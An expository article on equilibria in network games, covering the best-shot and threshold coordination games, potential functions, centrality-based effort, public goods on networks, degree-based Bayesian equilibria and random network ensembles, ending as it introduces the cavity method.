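# Network games and the cavity method for equilibria on random networks

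## Games played between neighbours

In a network game, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and the actions of their neighbours in a network. The players might be farmers who watch the next farm before trying a new crop, towns close enough to use each other's libraries, or researchers choosing software that has to work with their co-authors'. Each decision directly affects a few others and affects the rest of the population only through them. Economists and computer scientists developed the framework, and statistical physicists later added methods for counting and describing the possible outcomes on very large networks.

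### Networks, payoffs and equilibrium

A network consists of N players and a set of links, each connecting two players, who are called neighbours. The degree k_i of player i is the number of neighbours it has. Each player i chooses an action x_i, which in the games below is either 0 or 1. A profile lists one action for every player, so there are 2^N possible profiles. The payoff u_i measures how well player i does at a given profile.

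A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what its neighbours do. In a pure Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a single action that is a best response, so no player can gain by changing only its own action. Players may also randomise, taking action 1 with some probability. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own probability.

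John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, but some finite games have no pure equilibrium. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011) start from this fact in *Pure Nash Equilibria*. The standard example is matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two actions agree and the other wins if they differ. In each of the four profiles, the losing player would do better by switching. Most work on equilibria in large networks nevertheless concerns pure equilibria, and "equilibrium" alone means a pure equilibrium here.

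### Two origins

Computer scientists started from the size of a game's description. The usual description of a game with N players and two actions gives each player a table with one entry per action profile, which makes N tables of 2^N numbers. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001) proposed placing the players on a network and indexing each player's table only by that player's action and those of their neighbours. A player of degree K then needs 2^(K+1) entries, however large the population. For 20 players with four neighbours each, the full tables hold about 21 million numbers and the local tables hold 640. In *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, Lampis and Lu (2026) give the general size as N α^(Δ+1) for α actions per player and a largest degree of Δ, which grows exponentially with the largest degree but only linearly with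 the number of players.

Kearns and colleagues called such a game a graphical game, and computer scientists still use that name. The format changes only how a game is represented. Any game fits it, since one can link every player to every other and keep the original tables, but the tables are smaller only where players have few neighbours. An action can still affect the whole population as its effects pass from neighbour to neighbour. Kearns and colleagues used this link-by-link dependence on trees, which are networks without loops. Their algorithm starts at the outermost players and passes tables inwards, and each table lists the pairs of neighbouring strategies that are compatible with equilibrium play further out.

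Economists came to the same games with particular interactions in mind. Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006), in *Network Games*, mention public goods, job search, political alliances, trade, friendship and the collection of information. They wanted to know how the network shapes equilibrium behaviour, and cared less about how hard it is to compute. The main obstacle they identified is that even very simple games on networks have many equilibria, with "a bewildering range of possible outcomes".

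Their framework classifies games by how neighbours' actions affect a player's incentives. Actions are strategic complements if a player's gain from switching from action 0 to action 1 never falls when a neighbour makes the same switch, so action by neighbours encourages the player to act. They are strategic substitutes if that gain never rises, so action by neighbours discourages the player from acting. This classification is separate from whether a player benefits when its neighbours act. In both of the games that follow, a neighbour's move to action 1 never hurts anyone, but one game has strategic complements and the other has strategic substitutes.

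### The best-shot game

In the best-shot game, action 1 means contributing to a local public good, such as a piece of information or a fire brigade, and one contribution is enough for a whole neighbourhood. A player with access to the good enjoys a benefit v, whether the good is its own or a neighbour's. Contributing costs c, which is positive but smaller than v. Writing m_i for the number of player i's neighbours who take action 1, the payoffs are:

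| | No neighbour contributes (m_i = 0) | At least one contributes (m_i ≥ 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Player i contributes (x_i = 1) | v − c | v − c |
| Player i does not (x_i = 0) | 0 | v |

Comparing the rows shows that a player's best response is to contribute exactly when no neighbour does, which makes this a game of strategic substitutes. The name "best-shot game" comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who described a version without a network in 1983. *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* (Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour, 2018) suggests several everyday cases, including farmers deciding whether to risk a new technology and employees deciding whether to drive or ask a friend for a lift.

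Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2009), in *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets*, state that the equilibria of the best-shot game on a network are exactly its maximal independent sets. An independent set is a set of players, no two of whom are neighbours. It is maximal if adding any other player would put two neighbours in it.

In an equilibrium, no two contributors are neighbours, since otherwise either could stop contributing, keep the benefit and save c. The contributors therefore form an independent set. Every non-contributor has a contributing neighbour, since otherwise it could gain v − c by contributing. Adding any non-contributor to the set would therefore put two neighbours in it, so the set is maximal.

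Every maximal independent set gives an equilibrium in which its members contribute and the other players do nothing. A member has no contributing neighbour, so its best response is to contribute. A player outside the set has at least one contributing neighbour, because otherwise it could be added to the set, so its best response is to do nothing.

A maximal independent set need not be the largest possible. In a chain of three players, the middle player alone forms one, and the two end players together form another. If the players decide one at a time, in any order, and each contributes unless a neighbour already does, the contributors always form a maximal independent set. Since maximal independent sets are equivalent to equilibria, an equilibrium always exists.

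Dall'Asta and colleagues let players pay either the full cost of the good or nothing. The economists Yann Bramoullé and Rachel Kranton had studied a public goods game in which players may also pay part of the cost and share the burden with neighbours. Dall'Asta and colleagues justify dropping that option with a result from the earlier model, where an equilibrium is stable only if each player pays the full cost or nothing. The restriction to two actions therefore excludes none of that model's stable equilibria.

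### The threshold coordination game

The second game rewards agreement. Action 1 might be the adoption of a new product that is worth more the more of one's neighbours have it. In the form that Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, uses, player i has a threshold θ_i and the payoff

u_i = θ_i k_i (1 − x_i) + x_i m_i.

Player i has k_i neighbours, of whom m_i take action 1. Action 0 gives the player a safe payoff of θ_i k_i, and action 1 gives a payoff of m_i. The player therefore takes action 1 when m_i ≥ θ_i k_i, that is, when at least a fraction θ_i of its neighbours do, with ties going to action 1 by convention. The gain from switching to action 1 is m_i − θ_i k_i, which rises by one with each neighbour who takes it, so actions are strategic complements.

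When all thresholds are above 0 and at most 1, everyone playing 0 and everyone playing 1 are both equilibria. No player gains by switching to 1 if all its neighbours play 0, or by switching to 0 if they all play 1. The all-1 equilibrium also gives the highest total payoff, since each player earns k_i, the most it can earn. Players with thresholds outside this range are stubborn, always playing 0 if θ_i is above 1 and always playing 1 if θ_i is 0 or less.

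Dall'Asta's analysis relies on a further property, which is that the game has a potential. A potential is a single function of the whole profile that changes, whenever one player switches action, by exactly the amount that this player's payoff changes. Here the function is

V = (sum over links of x_i x_j) − (sum over players of θ_i k_i x_i).

To check this, suppose player i switches from 0 to 1 while m_i of its neighbours play 1. The first sum grows by m_i, because m_i more links now have a 1 at both ends, and the second grows by θ_i k_i. V therefore changes by m_i − θ_i k_i, which is the player's own gain. A switch from 1 to 0 reverses the sign of both the change in V and the gain.

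A game with a potential always has a pure equilibrium. There are finitely many profiles, so V has a maximum, and no player can gain by switching there because that would raise V above its maximum. Voorneveld (1996), in *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games*, credits the concept to Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley. Yildiz (2024), in the lecture slides *Potential Games*, gives a second proof. If players switch one at a time, each to their own advantage, V rises at every step, so no profile can repeat and the process must stop. It stops at a profile where nobody can gain, which is an equilibrium but not necessarily the profile with the highest V. The equilibria are the local maxima of V, the profiles where no single player's switch raises V.

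The second route also works with an ordinal potential, a function that rises or falls with the payoff of the player who switches, but not necessarily by the same amount. In the best-shot game, the number of contributors minus twice the number of links between contributors is an ordinal potential. When a player with m_i contributing neighbours starts contributing, this function changes by 1 − 2m_i, which, like the player's gain, is positive if no neighbour contributes and negative otherwise.

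### An example: two triangles

A small network illustrates the difference between the two games. Players A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and one link joins C and D. The network has seven links. C and D have degree 3 and the other four players have degree 2. There are 2^6 = 64 profiles.

In the coordination game with θ = 1/2 for everyone, a player of degree 2 takes action 1 if at least one neighbour does. C and D have degree 3, so they need at least two neighbours at 1. If A plays 1 in some equilibrium, then B has a neighbour at 1 and plays 1 as well, which gives C two neighbours at 1, so C also plays 1. The same argument works starting from B. If C plays 1, then A and B each have a neighbour at 1 and play 1 too. Each triangle is therefore either entirely at 1 or entirely at 0.

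Every combination of the two is an equilibrium. When A, B and C play 1, C has two neighbours at 1 whatever D does. When they play 0, C has at most one neighbour at 1, namely D, and one is not enough. The link between the triangles is too weak to carry action 1 across, or action 0. This gives four equilibria:

| Players at 1 | Potential V | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7 |
| A, B, C | −1/2 | 9.5 |
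| D, E, F | −1/2 | 9.5 |
| All six | 0 | 14 |

The tie-breaking convention does not affect the count, because every player strictly prefers its own action at each of these profiles, and some player strictly prefers to switch at each of the other 60. The table also shows that the potential does not measure welfare, since V is the same for all 0 and all 1 although the total payoff is twice as high at all 1. The potential reflects only the switching player's gain, not the benefit to that player's neighbours.

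In the best-shot game on the same network, each triangle has at most one contributor, because all three members are neighbours. Each also has at least one, because A's only neighbours are B and C, so if none of the three contributed, A would contribute. The same reasoning applies to E in the other triangle. Choosing one contributor from each triangle gives 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, and only the pair C and D fails, since they are neighbours. The eight equilibria are AD, AE, AF, BD, BE, BF, CE and CF. Each has two contributors and a total payoff of 6v − 2c.

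Under strategic complements, the number of players who take action 1 ranges from none to all six across the equilibria, and those who take it do so in groups of neighbours. Every equilibrium under strategic substitutes on this network has the same number of contributors, but who contributes differs.

Counting equilibria by hand quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. Dall'Asta and colleagues give the full count for one network of 20 players with four neighbours each. It has 128 best-shot equilibria: 2 with four contributors, 25 with five, 58 with six, 42 with seven and 1 with eight. They write that the only way to find them all was to check all 2^20 profiles, about a million. With 100 players, there are about 10^30 profiles.

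### One condition per player

Larger networks are approachable because an equilibrium, although it involves every player, is defined by local conditions. Checking whether player i is playing a best response requires only the actions of i and its neighbours. Gottlob and colleagues formalise this by giving each player a "Nash constraint", a list of the joint actions of the player and its neighbours at which the player cannot gain by switching. A profile is a pure equilibrium if and only if it satisfies all N constraints. Finding a pure equilibrium is thus a constraint satisfaction problem, like colouring a map so that no two adjacent countries share a colour.

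For player A in the two triangles, the best-shot constraint covers A, B and C and allows four of their eight joint actions: only A contributes, only B contributes, only C contributes, or both B and C contribute. The last satisfies A's constraint but violates those of B and C. Dall'Asta and colleagues split the best-shot conditions into two simpler kinds. Each link must have at most one contributor at its ends, and each player must have at least one contributor among itself and its neighbours.

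*Connectivity and equilibrium in random games* points out that these problems are unusual in that a player always has some action that satisfies its own constraint, whatever the neighbours do, since one of its actions must be best. No single constraint can therefore prevent an equilibrium on its own, and the difficulty is in satisfying all of them together. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, meaning that no fast general method is known, even with two actions and at most three neighbours per player.

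Ramezanpour, Realpe-Gomez and Zecchina (2011), in *Statistical physics approach to graphical games*, put the constraints into a form suited to counting. Let I_i equal 1 if player i is playing a best response and 0 if it is not. The product I_1 I_2 … I_N is then 1 at an equilibrium and 0 at every other profile, so

number of equilibria = sum over all 2^N profiles of I_1 I_2 … I_N.

Physicists call sums of this form partition functions. They have methods for evaluating them, at least approximately, without computing every term, including on large random networks.

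The sum is hard because the constraints overlap. With ties settled by convention, exactly one of a player's two actions is right for each combination of its neighbours' actions, so each I_i equals 1 at exactly half of all profiles. If the six conditions in the two triangles were independent, the expected number of equilibria would be 64 × (1/2)^6 = 1 in either game. The actual numbers are four and eight. The conditions are dependent because each player appears in its own constraint and in those of all its neighbours, and even two unlinked players appear in the same constraint if they share a neighbour.

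## How position in a known network changes behaviour

Some questions about behaviour on a particular network can be answered without counting its equilibria. *Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2012) surveys three approaches. One uses only the direction of incentives, another chooses payoffs simple enough that the game can be solved exactly, and a third assumes that players do not know exactly whom they will interact with.

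Strategic complementarity alone guarantees a greatest and a least equilibrium. If everyone starts at the highest action and players move to their best responses until nobody wants to change, they reach the greatest equilibrium. Starting from the lowest action leads to the least. Under strategic substitutes, a greatest and a least equilibrium need not exist. For example, the best-shot game has two equilibria on a star in which a central player is linked to three leaves that have no other links. Either the centre contributes alone, or all three leaves contribute and the centre does not. Neither equilibrium has every player doing at least as much as in the other, and a player's position does not determine whether it contributes.

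### When neighbours encourage effort

Position matters in a more definite way when effort can vary continuously and neighbours' efforts reinforce each other. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, solved a game of this kind. In its simplest form, each player i chooses an effort x_i of zero or more and receives

u_i = a x_i − x_i²/2 + δ x_i × (sum of neighbours' efforts).

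The number a is the return on the first unit of effort for a player whose neighbours do nothing, and the squared term lowers the return on each further unit. δ measures how much a neighbour's effort adds to the return on the player's own. Effort could be hours of study, for example, if studying is more rewarding when one's friends study too.

A small increase in effort changes the payoff at the rate a − x_i + δ × (sum of neighbours' efforts). Effort is best where this rate is zero, so the best response is

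x_i = a + δ × (sum of neighbours' efforts).

An equilibrium satisfies all N of these equations at once. Let G be the table, or adjacency matrix, with a 1 in row i and column j if i and j are neighbours and a 0 otherwise. Write x for the list of efforts, **1** for a list of N ones and I for the identity matrix. The equations become x = a**1** + δGx, and their solution is

x = a(I − δG)^(−1) **1**.

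Repeated substitution shows what the inverse matrix means. Replacing x on the right-hand side of x = a**1** + δGx by the whole right-hand side, again and again, gives

x = a(**1** + δG**1** + δ²G²**1** + δ³G³**1** + …).

Entry i of G^k **1** is the number of paths of k steps that start at player i, where a path may reuse links. Player i's effort is therefore a times the number of paths that start at i, with each path of k steps discounted by δ^k. Sociologists already used this discounted count, now called Katz–Bonacich centrality, to measure a person's standing in a network. Paths enter the solution because a player responds to its neighbours, who respond to theirs, and so on, including responses that return to the player who started them.

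On the star with a = 1 and δ = 0.2, the centre's effort is 1 plus 0.6 times a leaf's effort, and a leaf's effort is 1 plus 0.2 times the centre's. These equations give about 1.82 for the centre and 1.36 for each leaf. Counting paths gives the same answer. From the centre there is one path of no steps, three of one step, three of two steps (out to a leaf and back) and nine of three steps, so the sum begins 1 + 0.6 + 0.12 + 0.072. From a leaf the corresponding counts are one, one, three and three, so the sum begins 1 + 0.2 + 0.12 + 0.024. Most of the difference is in the one-step terms, 0.6 and 0.2, because the centre has two more neighbours than a leaf.

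The sum is finite only if the discount outpaces the growth in the number of paths. That growth depends on the largest eigenvalue of G, written μ. An eigenvalue is a number for which some list y, not all zeros, satisfies Gy = μy. The number of long paths grows by a factor of about μ per step, so the condition is

δμ < 1.

Ballester and colleagues prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. In the simple form above, this is because the return on the first unit of effort is at least a, which is positive, so nobody chooses zero. Every equilibrium must therefore solve the linear equations, which have only one solution.

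For the star, μ is √3, or about 1.73, and δ must stay below about 0.58. At δ = 0.6 the equations have only a negative solution, which cannot be an equilibrium, and best responses push effort up without limit. A student cannot study for more than 24 hours a day, so Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, also treat games with a ceiling on effort.

Ballester and colleagues find that total effort rises as the network becomes denser, because more links mean more paths. Players who gain no link also increase their effort. If two of the star's leaves become neighbours, with δ still at 0.2, their efforts rise from 1.36 to 1.74 and the centre's from 1.82 to 1.98. The third leaf's effort rises slightly, to 1.40, because the centre now does more.

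In the original model, each player's effort also discourages everyone in the population equally, as when criminals compete for the same victims. This scales all efforts down by a common factor, so they remain proportional to centrality.

Ballester and colleagues then asked which player's removal would reduce total effort the most. It is not always the player who exerts the most effort, because removing a player also destroys other players' paths. If b_i is player i's centrality and m_ii is the part of it from paths that end back at i, removing i lowers the total of all centralities by b_i²/m_ii. Their example has 11 players, with two fully linked groups of five and a middle player linked to two members of each group. Those four neighbours have the highest centrality. With δ = 0.1, removing one of them lowers the total by 3.28, compared with 2.92 for the middle player. With δ = 0.2, long paths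 matter more, and removing the middle player lowers the total by 41.67, compared with 40.33 for one of the four neighbours.

### When neighbours replace effort

Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, studied the opposite case, in which a neighbour's effort is a substitute for one's own. Goyal (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Networks*, sets out the model in steps. A player benefits from the sum of its own effort and its neighbours' efforts, and pays only for its own:

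u_i = f(x_i + sum of neighbours' efforts) − c x_i.

The benefit f increases with the sum, but at a decreasing rate. Effort is scaled so that a player with no neighbours would provide exactly 1, the level at which the marginal benefit of effort equals its marginal cost. The best response is then to make up any shortfall, so x_i is 1 minus the neighbours' total, or zero if that total is 1 or more.

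In a specialised equilibrium, every player is either a specialist, who provides the full amount of 1, or a free rider, who provides nothing. The specialists form a maximal independent set, for the same reasons as the contributors in the best-shot game, so every network has at least one such equilibrium. Bramoullé and Kranton find that many networks have no other kind, so players with the same tastes and costs end up behaving in opposite ways.

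When players can share the effort, there may be infinitely many equilibria. Two linked players, for example, can split it in any proportion, such as 0.3 and 0.7. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, checked every distinct network of four to ten players for such continuous ranges of equilibria. At least two thirds of the four-player networks have one, as do at least 99.5% of the ten-player networks.

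The star has only two equilibria, the two best-shot ones. In one, the hub provides 1 and the leaves provide nothing, because the hub supplies all of them. In the other, the hub provides nothing, so each of the three leaves provides 1 because it has no other neighbour. The hub can then free ride, and any one leaf would be enough to supply it. A well-connected player is therefore an efficient provider, since it supplies many neighbours at once, and is also easy to supply, since any of those neighbours can do it.

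Only one of the two equilibria is stable against small disturbances. If the hub is carrying everyone and its effort slips from 1 to 0.99, each leaf makes up the missing 0.01. The hub now receives 0.03 from the three leaves and cuts its own effort to 0.97. The leaves respond with 0.03 each, the hub drops to 0.91, and the process continues until the leaves do everything. If the leaves are already providing 1 each, a small slip by one of them still leaves the hub with far more than it needs, so the hub does nothing and the leaf recovers. Bervoets and Faure describe Bramoullé and Kranton's general criterion for stability, which applies to an equilibrium with no others arbitrarily close to it. The equilibrium must be specialised, and every free rider must have at least two specialist neighbours. Many networks have no equilibrium that meets this criterion. Bervoets and Faure instead define stability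 for whole connected ranges of equilibria, and show that every network has at least one stable range. Any range that contains a largest possible independent set is stable.

The equilibrium in which the hub provides the good is unstable, but it has the higher total payoff. When the leaves provide the good instead, total effort rises from 1 to 3, which costs an extra 2c. Only the hub benefits from the extra effort, and it gains less than 2c because each unit beyond the first is worth less than c to it. In the two-action best-shot game, by contrast, players cannot deviate by a small amount, so both equilibria pass the stability test.

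More generally, the best equilibrium depends on how quickly extra effort loses its value. *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks* (Pandit and Kulkarni, 2016) compares two extremes. If effort beyond the first unit is still worth almost c per unit, the highest total payoff is close to that of the specialised equilibrium whose specialists have the most links in total. If that extra effort is worth almost nothing and the network has no loops, the best choice is close to the equilibrium with the fewest specialists.

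A new link gives more people access to the good, but it can reduce welfare by weakening the incentive to provide it. Galeotti and colleagues illustrate this in the best-shot game with two separate stars, each with five leaves. Suppose the good is worth 1 to each player and contributing costs c. If only the two centres contribute, the 12 players have a total payoff of 12 − 2c. This is no longer an equilibrium once the centres are linked, because one of them would stop contributing. In the remaining equilibria, either one centre and the other star's five leaves contribute, for a total of 12 − 6c, or all ten leaves do, for 12 − 10c. The effect depends on where the link is added, since a link from one centre to a leaf of the other star would have left the original equilibrium intact.

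### Partial substitutes and the lowest eigenvalue

In many settings a neighbour's effort is only a partial substitute. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, allow for this by multiplying the neighbours' total by a number δ between 0 and 1:

x_i = 1 − δ × (sum of neighbours' efforts), or 0 if this is negative.

With δ = 1 this is the public goods game above. If everyone is active, the equilibrium is (I + δG)^(−1) **1**, which is the formula for complements with a = 1 and the sign of δ reversed. Paths with an even number of steps now raise effort and those with an odd number lower it, because a neighbour's effort discourages a player, while the effort of a neighbour's neighbour discourages the neighbour and so encourages the player.

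On the star, this reverses the ranking of centre and leaves:

| Interaction on the star | Centre's effort | Each leaf's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Complements, δ = 0.2 | 1.82 | 1.36 |
| None, δ = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Substitutes, δ = 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Substitutes, δ from 1/3 to just below 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Substitutes, δ = 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 |

The star has only one equilibrium for every δ below 1, and in it the hub does less than the leaves. The hub can be the sole provider only when its effort is a perfect substitute for theirs. If δ is 0.9 and the hub provides 1, each leaf still provides 0.1. The hub receives 0.27 from the three leaves, so it wants to provide less than 1.

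To find out when a network has a single equilibrium, Bramoullé and colleagues use a potential:

φ = (sum of x_i) − ½ (sum of x_i²) − δ (sum over links of x_i x_j).

It is an exact potential for one game with these best responses, and all games with the same best responses have the same equilibria. If φ has the shape of a single rounded hill, it has one peak and no other point at which every player is content, so the equilibrium is unique. Whether φ has this shape depends on how it curves. Moving all efforts in the direction of a list y that satisfies Gy = λy adds a curvature term of −½(1 + δλ) times the sum of the squares of y. The hill curves downwards in every direction only if 1 + δλ is positive for every eigenvalue λ of G. The most demanding case is the lowest eigenvalue, λ_min, which is negative in any network with links. This gives the condition

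δ |λ_min| < 1.

The condition guarantees a unique equilibrium on any network. It is also necessary when all players have the same degree, so there are then several equilibria as soon as δ |λ_min| exceeds 1, but it is not necessary in general. For the star, λ_min is −√3, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only up to δ = 0.58, although the equilibrium is unique up to 1. For a chain of four players, the condition gives the exact limit, about 0.62. Above that value, the equilibrium in which everyone is active coexists with two others, in which one end player provides 1, its neighbour provides nothing and the other two players share. *A Variational Approach to Network Games* (Melo, 2018) connects uniqueness to the lowest eigenvalue without assuming a particular payoff formula.

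The lowest eigenvalue is large in magnitude when the players divide into two sides with many links between them and few within them. When one side cuts its effort, the other raises its own, so effort can swing from one side to the other. Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks with six players and three neighbours each. In the first, the players form two sides of three, and each player is linked to everyone on the opposite side. The lowest eigenvalue is −3, so the equilibrium is unique only for δ below 1/3. Above that, either side can make all the effort in equilibrium. The second network consists of two triangles, with each player also linked to a counterpart in the other triangle. Its lowest eigenvalue is −2, and the equilibrium in which everyone makes the same effort remains stable up to δ = 1/2. When a player raises its effort, its two neighbours in the triangle cut theirs, but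 because they are also linked to each other, each one's cut reduces how much the other cuts.

Under complements, each player's equilibrium effort would be a/(1 − 3δ) in both networks. The largest eigenvalue is 3 in both, and counting links is enough to find effort because all players have the same degree. Under substitutes, it also matters whether a player's neighbours are linked to one another.

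Once δ |λ_min| exceeds 1, every stable equilibrium includes at least one player who does nothing. Even players in identical positions must then behave differently, so researchers who look only for equilibria in which they behave alike, as is common, can miss all the stable ones. Bramoullé and Kranton note in their 2015 survey that effort is proportional to centrality when interactions are weak enough for everyone to be active, but that little is known about how position affects effort once some players reach a limit.

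### When players know only their own degree

All the results so far assume that everyone knows the whole network. Galeotti and colleagues show that, even in simple games, this assumption implies little about how a player's degree affects their action. Suppose that taking action 1 lowers a player's payoff by a fixed amount c and raises it by a smaller amount α for each neighbour who also takes it. Take a group of three players and a separate group of four, with each player linked to everyone else in their group. If c is at most 2α, there is one equilibrium in which only the larger group, whose members have higher degree, takes action 1, and another in which only the smaller group does.

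One model of network games starts from the idea that players often choose before they know whom they will meet. A student deciding how many languages to learn for a diplomatic career may have a good idea of how many people the job will involve, but not of who they will be. In the model, each player knows its degree, meaning its number of neighbours, and has beliefs about its neighbours' degrees. A strategy σ(k) is the probability that a player of degree k takes action 1. The strategy is a symmetric Bayesian equilibrium if, when everyone else uses it, it gives players of every degree the highest expected payoff under their beliefs.

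The beliefs concern neighbours, who are not typical members of the population. A player with ten links is a neighbour to ten people and a player with one link to only one. If P(k) is the share of players with degree k, and the degrees of neighbours are independent, a neighbour has degree k with probability Q(k) = kP(k)/z, where z is the average degree. The chance that a neighbour takes action 1 is then

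q = sum over k of Q(k)σ(k).

Because degrees are independent, q is the same for players of every degree. If adding a neighbour who takes action 0 does not change payoffs, a player with k + 1 neighbours has a different incentive to act from a player with k only when the extra neighbour takes action 1. That neighbour increases the incentive under strategic complements and reduces it under strategic substitutes. The expected gain from acting therefore rises with degree under complements and falls with degree under substitutes. Galeotti and colleagues prove that every symmetric equilibrium follows the same pattern when these effects are strict. With two actions, players act above a threshold degree under complements and below one under substitutes.

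In both cases, high-degree players do at least as well as others if players benefit when their neighbours act. A player with k + 1 neighbours can copy the behaviour of a player with k, and the extra neighbour can only help. On a known network, a high-degree player can do worse, as when a hub provides the public good and everyone else benefits without contributing.

The threshold coordination game shows why the assumption about an extra neighbour matters. A player compares θ with the fraction of its neighbours who act, so an additional neighbour at 0 makes action 1 less attractive. With independent degrees, the expected gain from acting is k(q − θ). Its sign does not depend on k, so if all players have the same θ, degree does not affect which action is better. Degree matters if a player needs a fixed number of active neighbours. With the cost c and the gain α per active neighbour from the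 two-group example, the expected gain is αkq − c, and players act if k is at least c/(αq).

### The best-shot game with unknown neighbours

In the best-shot game, set the benefit of the good to 1 and its cost to c. Contributing gives a certain payoff of 1 − c. A player of degree k who does not contribute receives 1 if at least one neighbour does, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. Contributing is therefore a best response if

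(1 − q)^k ≥ c.

The chance that no neighbour contributes falls as a player's number of neighbours, k, rises, so players with few neighbours are the ones who contribute. This rules out the pattern in which the hub contributes and the leaves free ride.

There is only one symmetric equilibrium. If there were two with different values of q, (1 − q)^k would be lower for every degree k in the one with the higher q. Players of each degree would then contribute no more often in that equilibrium than in the other, so its q could not be higher.

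Galeotti and colleagues give an example with c = 25/64, or about 0.39. If a neighbour is equally likely to have degree 1 or 2, players of degree 1 contribute and players of degree 2 do not, so a neighbour contributes with probability q = 1/2. These choices are consistent because 1/2 is above 0.39 and (1/2)² is below it. If everyone has more links, so that a neighbour is equally likely to have degree 2 or 3, players of degree 2 contribute with probability 3/4 and players of degree 3 never do. Then q = 3/8, and (5/8)² is exactly 25/64, so players of degree 2 are indifferent and willing to randomise.

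Players of degree 2 contribute more often than before, yet a neighbour is less likely to contribute. This is possible because there are no longer any players with one link, who always contributed. The share of contributors in the whole population falls from about 67% to 45%. Under strategic complements, adding links does not have these opposing effects. If high-degree players do not tend to have low-degree neighbours, then for any equilibrium of the original network in which action rises with degree, the denser network has an equilibrium in which players of every degree act at least as much.

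This approach often leaves far fewer equilibria, though not always just one. In the coordination game with a fixed cost, everyone playing 0 is still an equilibrium. If α = 1, c = 1.5 and a neighbour is equally likely to have degree 1 or 4, there is another in which only players of degree 4 act. Each expects two active neighbours, enough to cover the cost.

This approach ignores the details of the particular network. The earlier network of 20 players with four neighbours each has 128 pure best-shot equilibria. If players know only that they and everyone else have four neighbours, there is one symmetric equilibrium, in which each player contributes with probability q, where (1 − q)^4 = c. With c = 25/64, q is 0.21. This probability is the same for every network in which all players have four neighbours. There is a 31% chance that neither a given player nor any of its neighbours contributes,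 which never happens in a pure equilibrium on the known network. Players may therefore want to change their choices once they see their neighbours' choices.

Galeotti and colleagues acknowledge the general objection that, when equilibria are selected by limiting what players know, the selection depends on exactly what they are assumed not to know. They answer that uncertainty about one's neighbours is a natural assumption for networks. Their extensions show that the details of what players know still matter. If players always have neighbours of the same degree as themselves, then in a coordination game with a low enough cost, any choice of which degrees act is an equilibrium, because players of each degree only need to match one another.

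More knowledge can have a similar effect. Suppose players also know their neighbours' degrees, and everyone has one or two neighbours. Galeotti and colleagues construct a game of strategic complements with an equilibrium in which two players whose only link is to each other both act, while everyone else, including all players with two neighbours, does nothing. Degrees are independent here, so if players knew only their own degree, those with more neighbours would act at least as much as those with fewer. An equilibrium in which action rises with both a player's own degree and its neighbours' degrees still exists, but it is no longer the only kind.

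## Why random networks are studied as ensembles

Like the players in the last model, researchers usually do not know the whole network. Otsuka (2025), in *Graphon games and an idealized limit of large network games*, notes that real social networks are often too large to map accurately, that the data are costly to collect and that privacy concerns can rule collection out. Many researchers therefore replace the single network with an ensemble, a probability distribution over networks, and study what holds for almost every network drawn from it. Only the researcher works with this distribution, and the players still know their own network.

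A prediction based on one measured network may also fail on a slightly different one. In *Graphon games*, Parise and Ozdaglar (2018) instead study what equilibria have in common across networks generated by the same random process. In one of their examples, each student in a class belongs to the smaller of two groups with probability 1/4. Two students become friends with probability 0.8 if they are in the same group and 0.1 otherwise, and friends' efforts are strategic complements. In classes of 16, the equilibria differ from class to class, although students in the smaller group tend to make less effort. With 100 or 250 students, effort within each group becomes almost deterministic.

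This happens partly because each student has more friends as the population grows. In a population of 250, a student in the smaller group has about 68 friends, so chance differences between friends average out. In the networks below, each player has only a few neighbours, however large N is, so chance still affects what each player does. Only population-wide quantities, such as the fraction who contribute, approach fixed values as N grows.

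Results that cover every possible network are often too weak to describe an ordinary one. Dall'Asta and colleagues cite Moon and Moser's 1965 theorem that a network of N players has at most 3^(N/3) maximal independent sets, and hence at most that many best-shot equilibria. A network of separate triangles reaches this limit, because any one of the three players in each triangle can be its sole contributor. With 300 players the limit is about 5 × 10^47, but a star with 300 players has only two equilibria. Similarly, finding the best-shot equilibrium with the fewest contributors is NP-hard, but that result describes the hardest networks, and the problem may be easier on most.

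### Three ensembles

In a random regular network, every player has K neighbours, and all networks with this property are equally likely. In an Erdős–Rényi network, each pair of players has a link with probability p, independently of all other pairs. Setting p = z/N keeps the average degree close to z as N grows. The degree distribution P(k), the share of players with k neighbours, is then a Poisson distribution:

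P(k) = e^(−z) z^k / k!

With z = 4, about 2% of players have no neighbours and another 2% have nine or more.

The configuration model allows any degree distribution. Each player receives one half-link for each neighbour it should have, and pairing all the half-links at random produces the network. *The structure and function of complex networks*, a review of the field, defines the model as the ensemble of all networks produced in this way, with equal weights. Some pairings link a player to itself or link two players twice. However, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) recall in *Zero-freeness for Random Regular Graphs up to the Replica Symmetry Breaking Threshold* that when all degrees are equal, the chance of avoiding both faults stays above a positive constant as N grows. For K = 3, this chance approaches e^(−2), or about 14%. Discarding the faulty pairings leaves a random regular network.

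In all three ensembles, the player at the end of a link has degree k with probability Q(k) = kP(k)/z, as in the earlier model of players' beliefs about their neighbours. The cavity method moves through a network link by link, so it needs the number of *other* neighbours that the player at the end of a link has. This number is the excess degree, r = k − 1, and its distribution is

q(r) = (r + 1) P(r + 1) / z.

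| Ensemble | Degree of a random player | Excess degree at the end of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Random regular | K | K − 1 |
| Erdős–Rényi | Poisson with average z | Poisson with average z |
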